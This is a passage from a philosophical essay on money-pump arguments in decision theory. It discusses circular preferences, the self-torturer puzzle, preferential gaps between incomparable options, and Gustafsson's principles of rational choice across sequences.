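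By this rule, an agent that ends the Upfront Money Pump with A− has an outcome it should not have chosen from the full set. In the free series, Mr. S. ends with B, which the rule would have allowed him to choose if the head had offered all three contracts at once. So even someone who tolerates circular preferences can call A− a bad ending, because it is slightly worse than A, but the free swaps lead to no ending that is bad in this way.

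Rabinowicz reaches a similar conclusion about A− without this rule. He calls a circle benign if some of its options are still worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. When preferences follow the majority, for instance, all the options in a circle may be equally worth choosing. But even in a benign circle, the agent should not choose A−, the option it started with minus a payment, because A− is worse than that option in one respect and the same in every other.

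A small improvement can have the same effect as a small worsening. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a series in which an agent that uses backward induction refuses the first offer and keeps A, although accepting every offer would have brought it back to A with a small bonus. The agent passes the narrow test, like Mr. S. in the first free series. But if it prefers A with the bonus to B, the Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes plain A, because A with the bonus beats A and B. In the free series, Mr. S. misses C instead, and the rule allows his final holding.

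Other lenient rules give different results. Gustafsson mentions an earlier proposal by Schwartz, the Generalized Optimal-Choice Rule, which permits choosing any option in a smallest group such that the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside it. A group that contains A must contain C, because the agent prefers C to A. It must also contain B, which the agent prefers to C, and A−, which the agent prefers to B. The smallest such group is therefore the whole set, so the rule allows A−. That seems a reason to reject the rule, since it would permit someone who could have A to choose A with a pointless fee attached.

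Even an agent that follows the Uncovered-Choice Rule can be exploited if it applies the rule naively, to only the options still available. In the standard money pump, such an agent may aim for B, which the rule allows, and accept the first two swaps. When the exploiter then offers A− for B, A is no longer available, so the rule requires the agent to take A−, the only option that the rule excluded at the start.

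Someone who accepts the Uncovered-Choice Rule can therefore make the complaint about A− without first rejecting the circle. The rule does not support the complaint about B, which rests on Mr. S.'s preference for A over B, so a defender of circular preferences can answer that this complaint begs the question.

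## Whether the test assumes that circular preferences are irrational

Defenders of circular preferences can make the same charge more forcefully against the wide test, which Mr. S. fails whichever post he ends up with. Any agent whose preferences run in a circle through all the available options also fails it, and anyone who knows those preferences can work this out before the first trade. If failing the wide test is always irrational, the trades aren't needed to show that something is wrong with such preferences.

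### One choice instead of a series

Gustafsson drew this conclusion himself in 2013. As Levy reports the argument, the department head could offer Mr. S. a single choice among all three contracts, and Mr. S. would have to sign for one post even though he preferred another. People had defended Mr. S. by saying that he would notice the pattern and stop trading, or plan ahead and accept only some of the offers. Neither defence works if there is no series of trades.

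Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. It is irrational to choose an option if one prefers another that is available.
2. An agent whose preferences run in a circle through all the available options cannot avoid doing this.
3. Rational preferences never force an agent to choose irrationally.

Levy doubts whether preferences between pairs carry over to a larger choice, and this is a doubt about step 2. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home would look cowardly when he could be in the mountains, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains would only look cultured. If he can choose from all three, he may happily go to Rome. Gustafsson had argued that Mr. S. must choose something, and that whatever he chooses, he will prefer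 something else. Levy answers that forcing someone to choose does not settle what he prefers when all three options are available.

One could say that Maurice has no circular preferences, because staying at home instead of climbing and staying at home instead of seeing Rome are different options for him. Levy accepts that this may be true of Maurice but adds, following Broome, that if people could always divide options this way, nobody could have circular preferences. So he also considers an agent that has no good reason to distinguish choosing C over A from choosing C over B. He claims that even this agent may view C differently when A and B are both available. This part of his case is weaker, because if it is irrational to care which of two options one turned down, it is hard to see why it would be rational to care that one turned down both.

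*The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* attacks step 2 differently. Piper argues that if Mr. S. makes only one choice, the post he signs for counts as the one he most prefers. A single choice cannot reveal conflicting preferences, so he can show that his preferences are circular only by choosing several times. This assumes that choices determine preferences, a theory that Piper attributes to Davidson and colleagues but rejects in other work. Piper says that anyone else who rejects it must explain what a preference is instead. Gustafsson now says that to have a preference is to be disposed to rank the options a certain way in one's mind if one compares them. Mr. S. can have three such dispositions before he signs anything, so Piper's objection does not apply to this version of step 2.

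### Two assumptions about rational choice

Chrisoula Andreou objects to step 1 instead. In *Disorderly Preferences*, a chapter of *Choosing Well* (2023), she defends circular preferences and reinterprets the money-pump argument. People who think that such preferences can be rational also think that someone who has them may choose one of the options in the circle. They therefore already reject step 1, and an argument that starts from it begs the question against them. Andreou adds that if the argument starts from step 1, the trades are a complicated distraction. Gustafsson agrees and concludes that the argument can do without the trades, while Andreou concludes that it needs a different starting point.

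A supporter of step 1 might answer that it is obvious, as Davidson and colleagues thought. It does seem obvious in ordinary cases, such as choosing between a good apple and a bruised one, but these cases support the more lenient Uncovered-Choice Rule just as well. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it prefers Y to X, it also prefers Y to anything it likes less than X. The rule then excludes X, as step 1 does. The two principles differ only when preferences are not transitive, so we can't use ordinary cases to decide between them.

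Andreou also notes that the argument depends on step 3. Even if Mr. S. would choose irrationally whichever post he took, this would discredit his preferences only if people whose preferences are in order never face a rational dilemma, a choice in which every option is irrational. Gustafsson defends a version of step 3 that he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. According to this principle, if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out that combination in every situation. The idea is that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, such as whether a scheming department head comes along.

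In Gustafsson's infinite series of offers, the agent would always have done better to stop one offer later. Step 1 therefore implies that it chooses irrationally wherever it stops, and step 3 then implies that its preferences are irrational, although all it prefers is more money to less. Gustafsson regards that preference as clearly rational, so he cannot accept both steps without restriction. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he keeps the ban on rational dilemmas and replaces step 1 with the Principle of Unexploitability. He mentions the single choice from three options only as an alternative argument, which he finds in a 1964 work by Tullock, and says that regretting every choice "may be a sign of irrationality in itself".

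Someone could save the original argument by limiting step 1 to finite sets of options. She might say that in the infinite series the problem lies in the offers, because the same agent would have a favourite among any finite number of them, whereas Mr. S. has no favourite among just three posts. But Mr. S. lacks a favourite because his preferences are circular, so faulting him for it assumes that circular preferences are irrational, which is the point in dispute.

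### The self-torturer

Andreou's main example comes from a 1990 paper by the philosopher Warren Quinn. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) gives a version with exact figures. A man wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (excruciating pain). He starts at 0. Once a week he can compare how all the settings feel and then move up by one if he likes. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

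The self-torturer cannot confidently tell neighbouring settings apart by how they feel, so he always prefers the higher one, which comes with an extra $10,000. But he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, where he would have $10 million and be in agony. His preferences therefore form a circle of 1,001 options. If he acts on them every week, he ends up at setting 1,000, which he strictly prefers less than setting 0, where he started.

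Nobody has charged him anything or tricked him. He fails the wide and narrow tests but passes the souring test. He has $10 million more at setting 1,000 than at setting 0, so he has not ended with just a worse version of setting 0.

Andreou thinks that the self-torturer's preferences may all be rational but that it would be irrational for him to end at setting 1,000. His preference for another setting cannot explain this, because he would have such a preference wherever he stopped. In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, Andreou (2023) distinguishes relational responses, such as preferences, which compare options, from categorial responses, which sort options into classes such as terrible, good and great. The self-torturer may prefer each setting to the one before and still consider some low settings great and the highest ones terrible. Andreou's standard is that a series of choices should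 not leave someone in a lower category than necessary. The self-torturer should therefore stop while things are still great, even though he prefers the next setting.

The standard has to apply to the whole series, because he would never find a reason to stop if he considered only the current move. The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single move takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly worse than good.

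### A less controversial complaint

Categories do not explain what is wrong with paying to keep what one already has, because Mr. S. might consider the full professorship good both with and without a $60 fee. Andreou has another principle for such cases, which Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, quotes from *Choosing Well*. According to this principle, it is irrational to make a choice or series of choices that leads to Y if some alternative X is the same as Y except in one respect that matters to the agent, and the agent prefers X in that respect.

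This explains the complaint about A− without relying on step 1. Someone with circular preferences can agree that ending with a soured post is a mistake when the unsoured one was available, because the comparison concerns only the fee. He does not have to accept that every dispreferred ending is a mistake.

Andreou's principle is broader than Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, because it does not mention walking away from an exploiter. If Mr. S. starts with A and ends with C− when he could have had C, he violates Andreou's principle but not Gustafsson's. This breadth causes a problem in the infinite series of offers. Stopping with ten dollars is the same as stopping with eleven except that it brings less money, so an agent violates the principle wherever it stops. Andreou could limit the principle to finite sets of options, as she does with a related condition that Budolfson quotes,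 about choosing an option that is worse than another.

Andreou's principle does not cover the free swaps. After them, Mr. S. may hold B when he could have kept A, but the two posts differ in both rank and salary. The self-torturer's first and last settings also differ in two respects, pain and money, and in his case Andreou can appeal to categories. But if Mr. S. considers all three posts good, neither of her standards counts against ending with B. The less controversial complaint about the original money pump therefore does not apply to the version without a payment.

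### Whether every step is worth taking

A defender of standard decision theory can reject the example itself, as Budolfson explains and others had argued before. Suppose every increase in pain is equally bad for the man, while each extra $10,000 is worth a little less to him than the one before. The early moves are worth it, but at some point the extra money no longer makes up for the extra pain. The setting just before that point is best for him, although vagueness and uncertainty may keep him from knowing exactly where it is. If he is rational, he does not prefer the next setting, so his preferences are not circular. Budolfson compares this to the way economists find the best level of pollution, beyond which more pollution does society more harm than good.

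If this is right, a man who stops at the best setting passes even the wide test. The response also gives someone who defends the circular preferences a reason to abandon one of them, because it starts from how much he values money and freedom from pain. The wide test gives him no such reason, because it takes all his preferences as given, and every ending is then objectionable.

Budolfson also describes a case that challenges this response. Suppose the man knows that he is at the best setting and can make just one more move, which would earn him $10,000 for a seemingly insignificant increase in pain. Even if the next setting is slightly worse for him overall, it may seem rational to prefer it. One could defend that preference on the principle that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. Critics will answer that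 insignificant amounts of pain add up to agony, which is how he gets to setting 1,000. Andreou can accept this and still defend each preference, because she has a separate reason for him to stop. The disagreement is about whether a difference too small to notice can make a preference irrational, and counting dispreferred endings does not help to settle it.

### Using only preferences

Andreou claims that no standard based only on preferences could explain why the self-torturer should not end at setting 1,000. She argues that without categories, every setting in the circle would be as permissible as any other. Thoma disagrees, arguing that if a standard can apply to a whole series of choices, as Andreou allows, it can take into account all the agent's preferences among the possible endings. Thoma proposes that an agent should not foreseeably end with an option that the Uncovered-Choice Rule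 would exclude from the full set.

Suppose the man compares neighbouring settings by the money alone, and all other pairs by how good his life would be overall. His life gets steadily better up to setting 200 and steadily worse after that, until it is worse at setting 1,000 than at setting 0. He then prefers setting 200 to every other setting except 201.

| Where he stops | Wide test | Narrow test | Thoma's proposal |
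|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails: he prefers 1 | Passes | Excluded: he prefers 200 to it and to everything it beats |
| 200 | Fails: he prefers 201 | Passes | Allowed: only 201 beats it, and 201 does not beat 202, which 200 beats |
| 500 | Fails: he prefers 501 | Fails: he held 200 | Excluded, for the same reason as 0 |
| 1,000 | Fails: he prefers 0 | Fails: he held 0 | Excluded: it beats only 999, and he prefers 200 to both |

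Thoma's proposal therefore rules out the disastrous ending without ruling out every ending. It does not assume that circular preferences are irrational, and it applies even if nobody pays anything. To follow it, the man must at some point refuse the next setting although he prefers it. He may accept 201, which the rule also allows, but he must stop before 203, which the rule excludes because he prefers 200 both to 203 and to every setting he likes less than 203. Thoma thinks this is no stranger than what the rule requires in a single choice from a circle, where people must also take one option although they prefer another.

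The result depends on his preferences between settings that are far apart. Suppose he has only the preferences in Quinn's description: he prefers each setting to the one before, and setting 0 to setting 1,000. Then 0 is the only setting he prefers to 1,000. Because he prefers 1,000 to 999, the rule would exclude 1,000 only if he also preferred 0 to 999, and the description does not include that preference. The rule excludes nothing in this case. One of the remarks that Thoma quotes from Andreou is about such a man, and it is right about him. Thoma assumes a man who also has sensible preferences about the other pairs of settings, as most real people would.

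Mr. S. has no preferences beyond the three pairs in his circle, so the Uncovered-Choice Rule allows all three posts, and Thoma's proposal lets him end with any of them. Free swaps can lead to a final holding that is bad even by a standard that tolerates circular preferences, but only when the circle is longer than his.

Thoma does not think that preferences are the final standard, however. People usually form an overall preference from their attitudes to particular features, such as pain and money, and they can make mistakes when they do. Someone might even come to prefer A− to A although the only difference is a fee he would like to avoid. Thoma would still call it irrational for him to end with A−, because his preference misrepresents what he cares about. Thoma makes the same point against Andreou's categories, since people can also misjudge whether an option is good or great.

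This view helps explain why Andreou's principle about single respects is persuasive, but it weakens the complaint about Mr. S.'s free ending. The only ground for that complaint is his overall preference for A over B. If overall preferences can be mistaken, he could answer that this one was, and ending with B would not prove him wrong.

### Whether the narrow test avoids the charge

Any agent can pass the narrow test by refusing every offer, so unlike the wide test, it does not count against every ending. In the invented example, the self-torturer passes if he stops at any setting up to 200 and fails if he stops at 202 or later. The narrow test also blocks Gustafsson's 2013 shortcut. If Mr. S. chooses once among three contracts and holds none of them beforehand, he has nothing to give up, so he passes whichever one he signs. An argument that measures the loss by the narrow test therefore needs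 the series of trades.

Andreou objects to a similar test, which compares the final holding only with what the agent had at the start. In a passage that Thoma quotes, she points out that the self-torturer must settle for some setting although he prefers another that is available. Once we allow this, she argues, it is "ad hoc" to forbid him to end with something he likes less than what he started with. The objection applies to the narrow test too. Under that test, his preference for 0 counts against him if he stops at 1,000, but his preference for 201 does not count against him if he stops at 200. A defender of the narrow test has to explain why a preference for something the agent once had should count for more than a preference for something the agent could still get.

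Anyone can pass the narrow test, but that answer is not enough. Anyone can also pass Andreou's and Thoma's standards, at least when the number of options is finite, and both rule out the self-torturer's stopping at 0, which the narrow test permits. A better answer is that the man who reaches 1,000 gave up something he preferred, whereas the man who stops at 200 only passed something up. But this appeals to a difference in how they got there. According to Gustafsson, the description of a final outcome should already include everything the agent cares about. If the man cares only about pain and money, and not about which settings he has held, then his preferences do not explain why giving something up should be worse than passing it up. The narrow test therefore needs a further principle about giving things up.

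Any such principle would need an exception for people who are still finding out what they prefer. Budolfson doubts that anyone could pick the best setting in advance, even after trying them all, because nobody knows beforehand what it is like to live with so much pain and so much money. He advises moving up until one can tell that one has passed the best setting, and then stopping. Someone who follows this advice ends with a setting he likes less than one he held and could have kept, so he fails the narrow test. But he has not obviously done anything irrational, since he had no better way to find out where to stop. The narrow test is more plausible for someone like Mr. S., who knows from the start what the head will offer and how he ranks the posts.

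Even for Mr. S., failing the test does not by itself show that his circular preferences are irrational. He could have kept A by refusing to trade, so his preferences lead him to B only if he acts on them at each offer, either myopically or by backward induction. The argument against his preferences therefore needs the premise that a rational agent acts on its preferences in this way. Andreou rejects that premise, since she thinks the self-torturer should at some point refuse a setting he prefers. She can agree that a man who gives up A for B has made a mistake, but attribute the mistake to his trading rather than to his preferences.

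## Free swaps between options the agent cannot rank

The complaint about Mr. S.'s free ending relies on his preference for A over B, one of the three preferences in dispute. An agent with a preferential gap can reach a bad ending by free swaps without any such disputed preference. Suppose the agent prefers A to its souring A−, a worse version of A, but has preferential gaps between A and B and between A− and B. It starts with A, swaps A for B, and then swaps B for A−. It never takes something it likes less than what it gives up, yet it ends with A−, which it likes less than the A it started with. Gustafsson calls this series of swaps the Single-Souring Money Pump.

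### Three careers

Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives the example of an army career, a good church career and a much worse church career. A person may be unable to rank the army career against either church career, although the good church career is clearly better than the other.

To turn this into a series of swaps, suppose a graduate has secured the good church career (A). A recruiter offers her an army career (B) if she gives up A. If she accepts, a bishop later offers her the worse church career (A−) if she leaves the army. A− is a souring of A because the work is the same but the pay is much lower. The graduate knows about both offers from the start, and refusing either one ends the series.

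| Offers accepted | Final holding | Wide test | Narrow test | Souring test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | Passes: she prefers neither B nor A− to it | Passes | Passes |
| One | B | Passes: she prefers neither church career to it | Passes | Passes |
| Two | A− | Fails: she prefers A, which was open to her | Fails: she held A | Fails: A− is a souring of A |

When Mr. S. had three posts open to him, he failed the wide test wherever he stopped, so the test could not help him decide where to stop. The graduate passes all three tests if she ends with A or B, but fails all three with A−. The simple principle from 1955, that a rational choice selects an option to which no other is preferred, gives the same result. If she could choose among all three careers at once, the principle would allow either the good church career or the army, but not the worse church career.

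The objection that the test begs the question is also weaker here. The dispute is about whether she may have gaps between the army and church careers. The complaint about her ending relies only on her preference for the better-paid of two otherwise identical careers, and defenders of gaps have no reason to reject that preference. Andreou's principle about single respects also covers this ending, although it did not cover Mr. S.'s free swaps.

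Chang (1997), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on incommensurable values, had already described a similar case. Someone is about to drink a cup of hot, freshly brewed tea when you offer her coffee for it. She cannot compare the two for taste, and she accepts. Before she drinks the coffee, you offer her tea that is less hot and less fresh than the first cup. She cannot compare this tea with the coffee either, so she swaps again. She ends up with tea that she thinks tastes worse than the tea she started with.

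Chang's drinker fails the narrow test because she held the hot tea first. The woman in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* never held the better tea, so she passes. The graduate would also pass the narrow test if she had been choosing her first career and had gone straight into the army, but she would still fail the wide test.

### How large the loss can be

A much worse church career could still be impossible to rank against the army. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2021), explains how this can happen with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother, who badly needs him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Broome varies only the option of leaving. Leaving is better if the journey is easy and the student is likely to contribute a great deal, and staying is better if the journey is very dangerous and likely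 to fail. Between these extremes there is plausibly a range of journeys for which neither option is definitely better.

Two journeys can both fall within this range even if one is far more dangerous than the other. A student who swapped the safer journey for staying, and then staying for the more dangerous journey, would end up with considerably worse prospects than he started with. The most he could lose in these two swaps is the width of the range. Staying is definitely better than any journey below the range, so he would have a reason to refuse the second swap if it offered one.

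A longer series can avoid this limit by making both kinds of option worse in turn. After taking the worse church career, the graduate may be unable to rank it against an army career with somewhat lower pay. If she takes that, she may be unable to rank it against an even worse church career. Chang warns that if this continued across many kinds of options and values, it would leave people with lives "barely worth living". She calls such a person a merit pump, because each round removes some of what made the person's options good, whether or not anyone collects a payment.

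### Why indifference does not have the same result

If the graduate were indifferent between A and B, she could still accept the first swap, but she would have a reason to refuse the second. She prefers A to A−, so if B is exactly as good to her as A, she should also prefer B to A−. She would therefore end with either A or B.

Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, applies the same reasoning to the value of two holidays. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper, less exciting beach holiday in Florida. Suppose neither is better for her overall. If they were exactly equal, adding five kronor (about half a euro) to the price of the Churchill trip would make it worse than Florida, and it seems absurd that such a small difference could decide which holiday is better.

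One could answer that either one holiday is better or the two are equal, and Katie does not know which. Elson uses the term "eliminativists" for people who give this answer in every such case. The argument from small changes does not refute them, because a person who doesn't know how two options compare will usually still not know after a change of five kronor.

Elson, Broome and Chang are mainly concerned with which option is better, while a preferential gap concerns how the agent ranks the options. Gustafsson asks what practical difference there is between a gap and indifference. Both are symmetric, so an agent with a gap between A and B also has a gap between B and A. Suppose an agent's preferences fully obey expected utility theory, and we replace every case of indifference with a gap, changing nothing else. Gustafsson points out that the gaps alone would not make the agent easier to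 exploit.

Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap between two options must remain after some souring of at least one of them. If any souring of either option, however slight, would settle the comparison, he treats the pair as a case of indifference. This weak condition is enough for the two swaps, because the series can begin with whichever option can be soured without closing the gap.

Gustafsson also assumes that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other, because whatever makes the comparison perplexing should affect both sides alike. A person who cannot compare existing with never having existed seems to be a counterexample. Her life could be slightly worse, but it is hard to say what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson replies that the assumption can be limited to outcomes that could result from some decision the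 agent might face, which excludes never having existed. The two-swap case does not need this assumption, but longer series that use soured versions of both options do.

### When the missing ranking is vague

Broome thinks that when neither of two options seems better, the explanation is vagueness. He distinguishes hard incommensurateness, where it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, from soft incommensurateness, where it is vague which is better, much as it can be vague whether a reddish orange is redder than a purple. A preferential gap, as defined so far, corresponds to the hard kind. Broome argues that betterness has only the soft kind.

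The difference affects the table. Broome treats a vague comparison as a collection of sharp ones, each an acceptable way of making it precise. A claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them. If the graduate's preferences are vague in this way, some sharp rankings put the army above both church careers, some put it below both, and others may put it in between. Ending with A fails the wide test on a ranking with the army at the top, because she prefers B, and ending with B fails on a ranking with the army at the bottom.

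Therefore, if she ends with A or B, she no longer definitely passes the wide test, though she doesn't definitely fail it either. If she ends with A−, she fails on every ranking, because all of them put A above A−.

Whether the gap is hard or vague matters more for the swaps. If it is hard, she never trades for something she likes less. If it is vague, then however her preferences are made precise, at least one of her two swaps is for something she likes less, although it is indefinite which one. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* gives a similar reason for keeping the two cases apart. The money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may have hard gaps, but it still works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

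### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

The graduate can avoid the bad ending without acting against any of her preferences. She may simply stay in the army when the bishop makes his offer. Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza introduced a distinction in 2010 for cases like this one, and Gustafsson now uses four terms for series of offers that can exploit an agent:

- A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step.
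- It is permitting if rationality permits the agent to go along at every step.
- It is non-prohibiting if going along is not irrational at any step.
- It is non-forcing if it is non-prohibiting and there is at least one step at which rationality does not require the agent to go along.

The Upfront Money Pump is forcing for an agent that uses backward induction, because such an agent must pay at the first offer. The two-swap series is at most non-forcing. At the second offer, the graduate does not prefer A− to B, so her preferences do not require her to leave the army.

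None of the earlier ways of choosing requires her to end with A−, but none clearly prevents it. If she chooses myopically, she may accept or refuse each offer. If she chooses naively, she may take the first swap because she is aiming for B, but then only B and A− are left, and she may take A−. Ordinary backward induction gives her no clear answer, because her preferences do not settle what she would do at the second offer. Gustafsson adds a rule of precaution for such cases, under which she would refuse the first swap. He also describes a longer series of offers that is forcing for someone who follows that rule.

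Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps implausible as schemes for making money. After the first swap, the agent may keep B, so the trader has only exchanged B for A. That may not benefit the trader, and it doesn't harm the agent. If the graduate tossed a fair coin at each offer, she would keep A half the time, end with B a quarter of the time, and end with A− a quarter of the time. Over ten separate series of these offers, though, she would have about a 94 per cent chance of ending at least one with a souring of what she started with. A non-forcing pump can therefore still be a serious problem for someone who makes many such choices and treats each as open.

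Such a pump is harder to turn into an argument against the preferences themselves. Gustafsson's Principle of Preferential Invulnerability applies only to preferences that would force an agent to choose irrationally, and the graduate's preferences do not force her to here. She can keep A, or take B and stay there, and both endings pass every test. Because these endings are available, it is clear what is wrong with ending up with A−, but the series does not show that anything is wrong with having the gaps.

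### Whether she may choose either option

Calling the pump non-forcing assumes that neither swap is irrational. The usual support is what Elson calls the Arbitrary Choice Thesis, the principle that one may choose either of two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. If B is no better than A, it is hard to see how keeping A could be wrong. But Elson notes that it is also hard to see why both choices should be permissible if the options are not equally good. Without restrictions, the thesis allows what Elson calls value-pumping. It permits Katie to choose a trip to Florida over one to Churchill, and then a more expensive Churchill trip over Florida, although she may not choose the more expensive Churchill trip over the cheaper one.

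Chang thinks nobody can justify choosing between truly incomparable options, because on her view, comparativism, a justified choice depends on how the alternatives compare. Neither of the tea drinker's swaps would then be justified, but neither would keeping the hot tea when she was first offered coffee. Chang uses the example to challenge people who disagree with her, such as Joseph Raz, who thinks that reason can leave several options eligible and that the will then selects one. She asks them for a well-motivated account of how practical reason prevents people from becoming merit pumps.

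Chang also thinks that many options that seem incomparable are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argues that the pump applies to this relation too. His central premise is that value guides choice. An agent may not choose the less valuable of two objects, but may choose either if they are equally valuable or on a par. An agent who accepts this and a few other plausible premises can be exploited. If hot tea and coffee are on a par, and so are coffee and warm tea, Peterson's premise permits both of the drinker's swaps.

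Unlike Peterson, Gustafsson thinks that when there is a gap between two options, rationality neither permits nor prohibits choosing either of them. By his definition, choosing an option is irrational only if choosing it is not permitted and avoiding it is permitted, so when neither option is permitted, neither is irrational. The two-swap series is therefore non-prohibiting but not permitting on his view, whereas it is permitting on Peterson's. Gustafsson says this difference does not matter for his argument, which needs only the claim that neither option is irrational.

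A transfer principle would also support that claim: if choosing one of two incomparable options is not wrong, neither is choosing the other. When the recruiter calls, keeping the good church career is surely not wrong, so neither is joining the army. Once she is in the army, staying is not wrong, so neither is leaving for the worse church career.

The transfer principle gives the wrong result if all three careers are on offer at once. Choosing the army is not wrong, since she prefers neither church career to it. The army and the worse church career are incomparable, so the principle implies that choosing the worse church career is not wrong either. But it clearly is wrong, because she could have the better church career instead, which the principle does not take into account.

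A defender of the principle could limit it to choices between exactly two options. The limited principle still covers the bishop's offer, when only the army and the worse church career are left. Whether it covers the recruiter's offer depends on what the graduate expects to do next. If she is sure she would stay in the army, she is in effect choosing between A and B, and the principle applies. If she is sure she would leave for the worse church career, she is in effect choosing between A and A−, which she can rank, so the principle does not apply and she should refuse. If she doesn't know, all three endings are still possible, as they are when all three careers are on offer at once. Gustafsson makes a related criticism of Peterson's argument that accepting the first trade must be permissible. He says the argument tacitly assumes that the agent chooses myopically, and that foresight can block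 it.

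## Which choice in the sequence was the mistake

If the graduate joins the army and then leaves it for the worse church career, she ends with A− when she could have kept A. Anyone who calls her irrational should be able to say when she went wrong, but in neither swap did she take something she liked less than what she gave up.

Gustafsson thinks that at least one choice in a sequence is irrational if the sequence violates a requirement of rationality and the agent's preferences and credences (degrees of belief) are not irrational. This is his Principle of Rational Decomposition.

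He argues that nobody chooses a sequence all at once. Suppose the graduate's sequence was irrational, but nothing she chose, believed or preferred at any moment was. Then there was no moment at which the requirement could have steered her away from completing it. If the requirement did apply at a particular moment, and required her to stay in the army when the bishop called, then leaving was irrational and the principle holds after all.

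The principle does not apply to Mr. S., because Gustafsson considers his circular preferences irrational at every moment he has them. Gustafsson gives the same reason for denying that the self-torturer refutes the principle. The man's moves all look sensible and the series is a disaster, but his preferences are also circular, and Gustafsson thinks the money pump against such preferences discredits them. This reply doesn't beg the question, because that money pump does not rely on Rational Decomposition. But it won't persuade Andreou, who thinks the man's preferences may be rational even if the series is irrational.

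Andreou's solution needs requirements of rationality that apply directly to series of choices. Thoma calls this revisionary, because many decision theorists accept time-slice rationality, the view that every requirement of rationality applies at a single time. Ryan Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. Gustafsson objects to requirements on series only when they are irreducible. A requirement on the whole series could still guide the graduate if she remembered it when the bishop called. But it would then forbid leaving because of something she had given up earlier, which conflicts with decision-tree separability.

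### Why joining the army takes the blame

When the bishop calls, the graduate can still reach only B and A−. She doesn't prefer either one to the other, so by decision-tree separability, leaving the army is not irrational.

Gustafsson sees no reason why the graduate, when the bishop makes his offer, should care whether her earlier choice was rational. If she assumed it was, she could reason that joining the army made sense only if she was not going to end up with A−, so she must now stay in the army. Game theorists call this forward induction, and players use it to predict what other players will do next. But no choices follow the bishop's offer, so she has nothing to predict. The better-paid church career is gone whatever she does, so its loss is a sunk cost. If she later regrets a choice, it should be joining the army, because that was when she turned down a career she prefers to the one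 she has.

Gustafsson now accepts the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, according to which the rationality of an option, a preference or a credence at a choice point does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may depend on what the agent expects to choose, so the principle is compatible with backward induction. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he took roughly the view that joining was a mistake only if she went on to leave. He has since given up that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on events that have not happened yet.

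Gustafsson combines these principles with the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which condemns going on and ending with A− when one could have taken A at the start. Applied to the graduate, his proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that she joins the army and that neither this choice nor her preferences and credences are irrational.
2. Consider what would be true if she then left for A−. Her earlier preferences and credences would be the same as they are now, and by Future-Choice Independence they would still not be irrational.
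3. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, her sequence of choices would be irrational.
4. By Rational Decomposition, joining or leaving would therefore be irrational.
5. By decision-tree separability, leaving would not be irrational, so joining would be.
6. By Future-Choice Independence, joining is then irrational whether or not she leaves, which contradicts the supposition.

The conclusion is a requirement Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y. If it prefers X to X−, does not prefer Y to X−, and knows what choices it faces, it must take X.

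Surprisingly, Precaution implies that a graduate who joins the army and serves until she retires has chosen irrationally, because she took a risk, even if nothing came of it. She still passes the wide, narrow and souring tests, which concern where she ends up.

Gustafsson also gives a more direct argument against joining, which he considers slightly less conclusive. Joining could lead to A−, which the graduate likes less than A, but not to anything she prefers to A. He generalises this into precautionary backward induction, under which it is irrational to choose X over Y if some possible outcome of X is less preferred than some possible outcome of Y, and no possible outcome of Y is less preferred than any possible outcome of X. The rule counts only outcomes that the agent could reach without further irrational choices.

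The claim that there is no upside is less obvious for a gap than for indifference. The army would give her things that the church would not, and she cannot say whether they make up for what she would lose. She prefers neither A to B nor B to A.

### When she expects to stay

Suppose the graduate has a habit of keeping what she has whenever she can't rank two options. She is certain she would turn the bishop down, so as far as she can tell, joining the army leads to B. It is hard to see why she should take precautions against A−.

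Gustafsson replies that none of his proof's premises concern what she expects, so they should be just as plausible when she is certain. He suspects that people who find the conclusion puzzling assume it would be irrational for her to break her habit. That assumption would block the proof, but it conflicts with decision-tree separability, because the habit does not change what she can still reach.

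However, the Irrationality of Single Sourings seems less plausible if she had excellent grounds for expecting to stay and then, for once, left. The premise requires her to know which offers are coming, but not how she will respond to them, so she may have made a reasonable mistake about what she would do. Gustafsson allows that someone who loses to a better-informed trader need not be irrational, and a well-founded but false prediction seems like a similar excuse. A defender of the premise could answer that, unlike the trader's victim, she could have made her prediction come true by staying.

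The same issue comes up in a counterexample to Rational Decomposition that Rabinowicz proposed in 2012 and Gustafsson discusses. Rabinowicz treats a preferential gap as indecision between complete rankings. Suppose the graduate is undecided between two:

- B, then A, then A−
- A, then A−, then B

Neither joining the army nor leaving it is irrational by itself, because B is above A on one ranking and A− is above B on the other. But together the two choices replace A with A−, which is irrational because A is above A− on both rankings.

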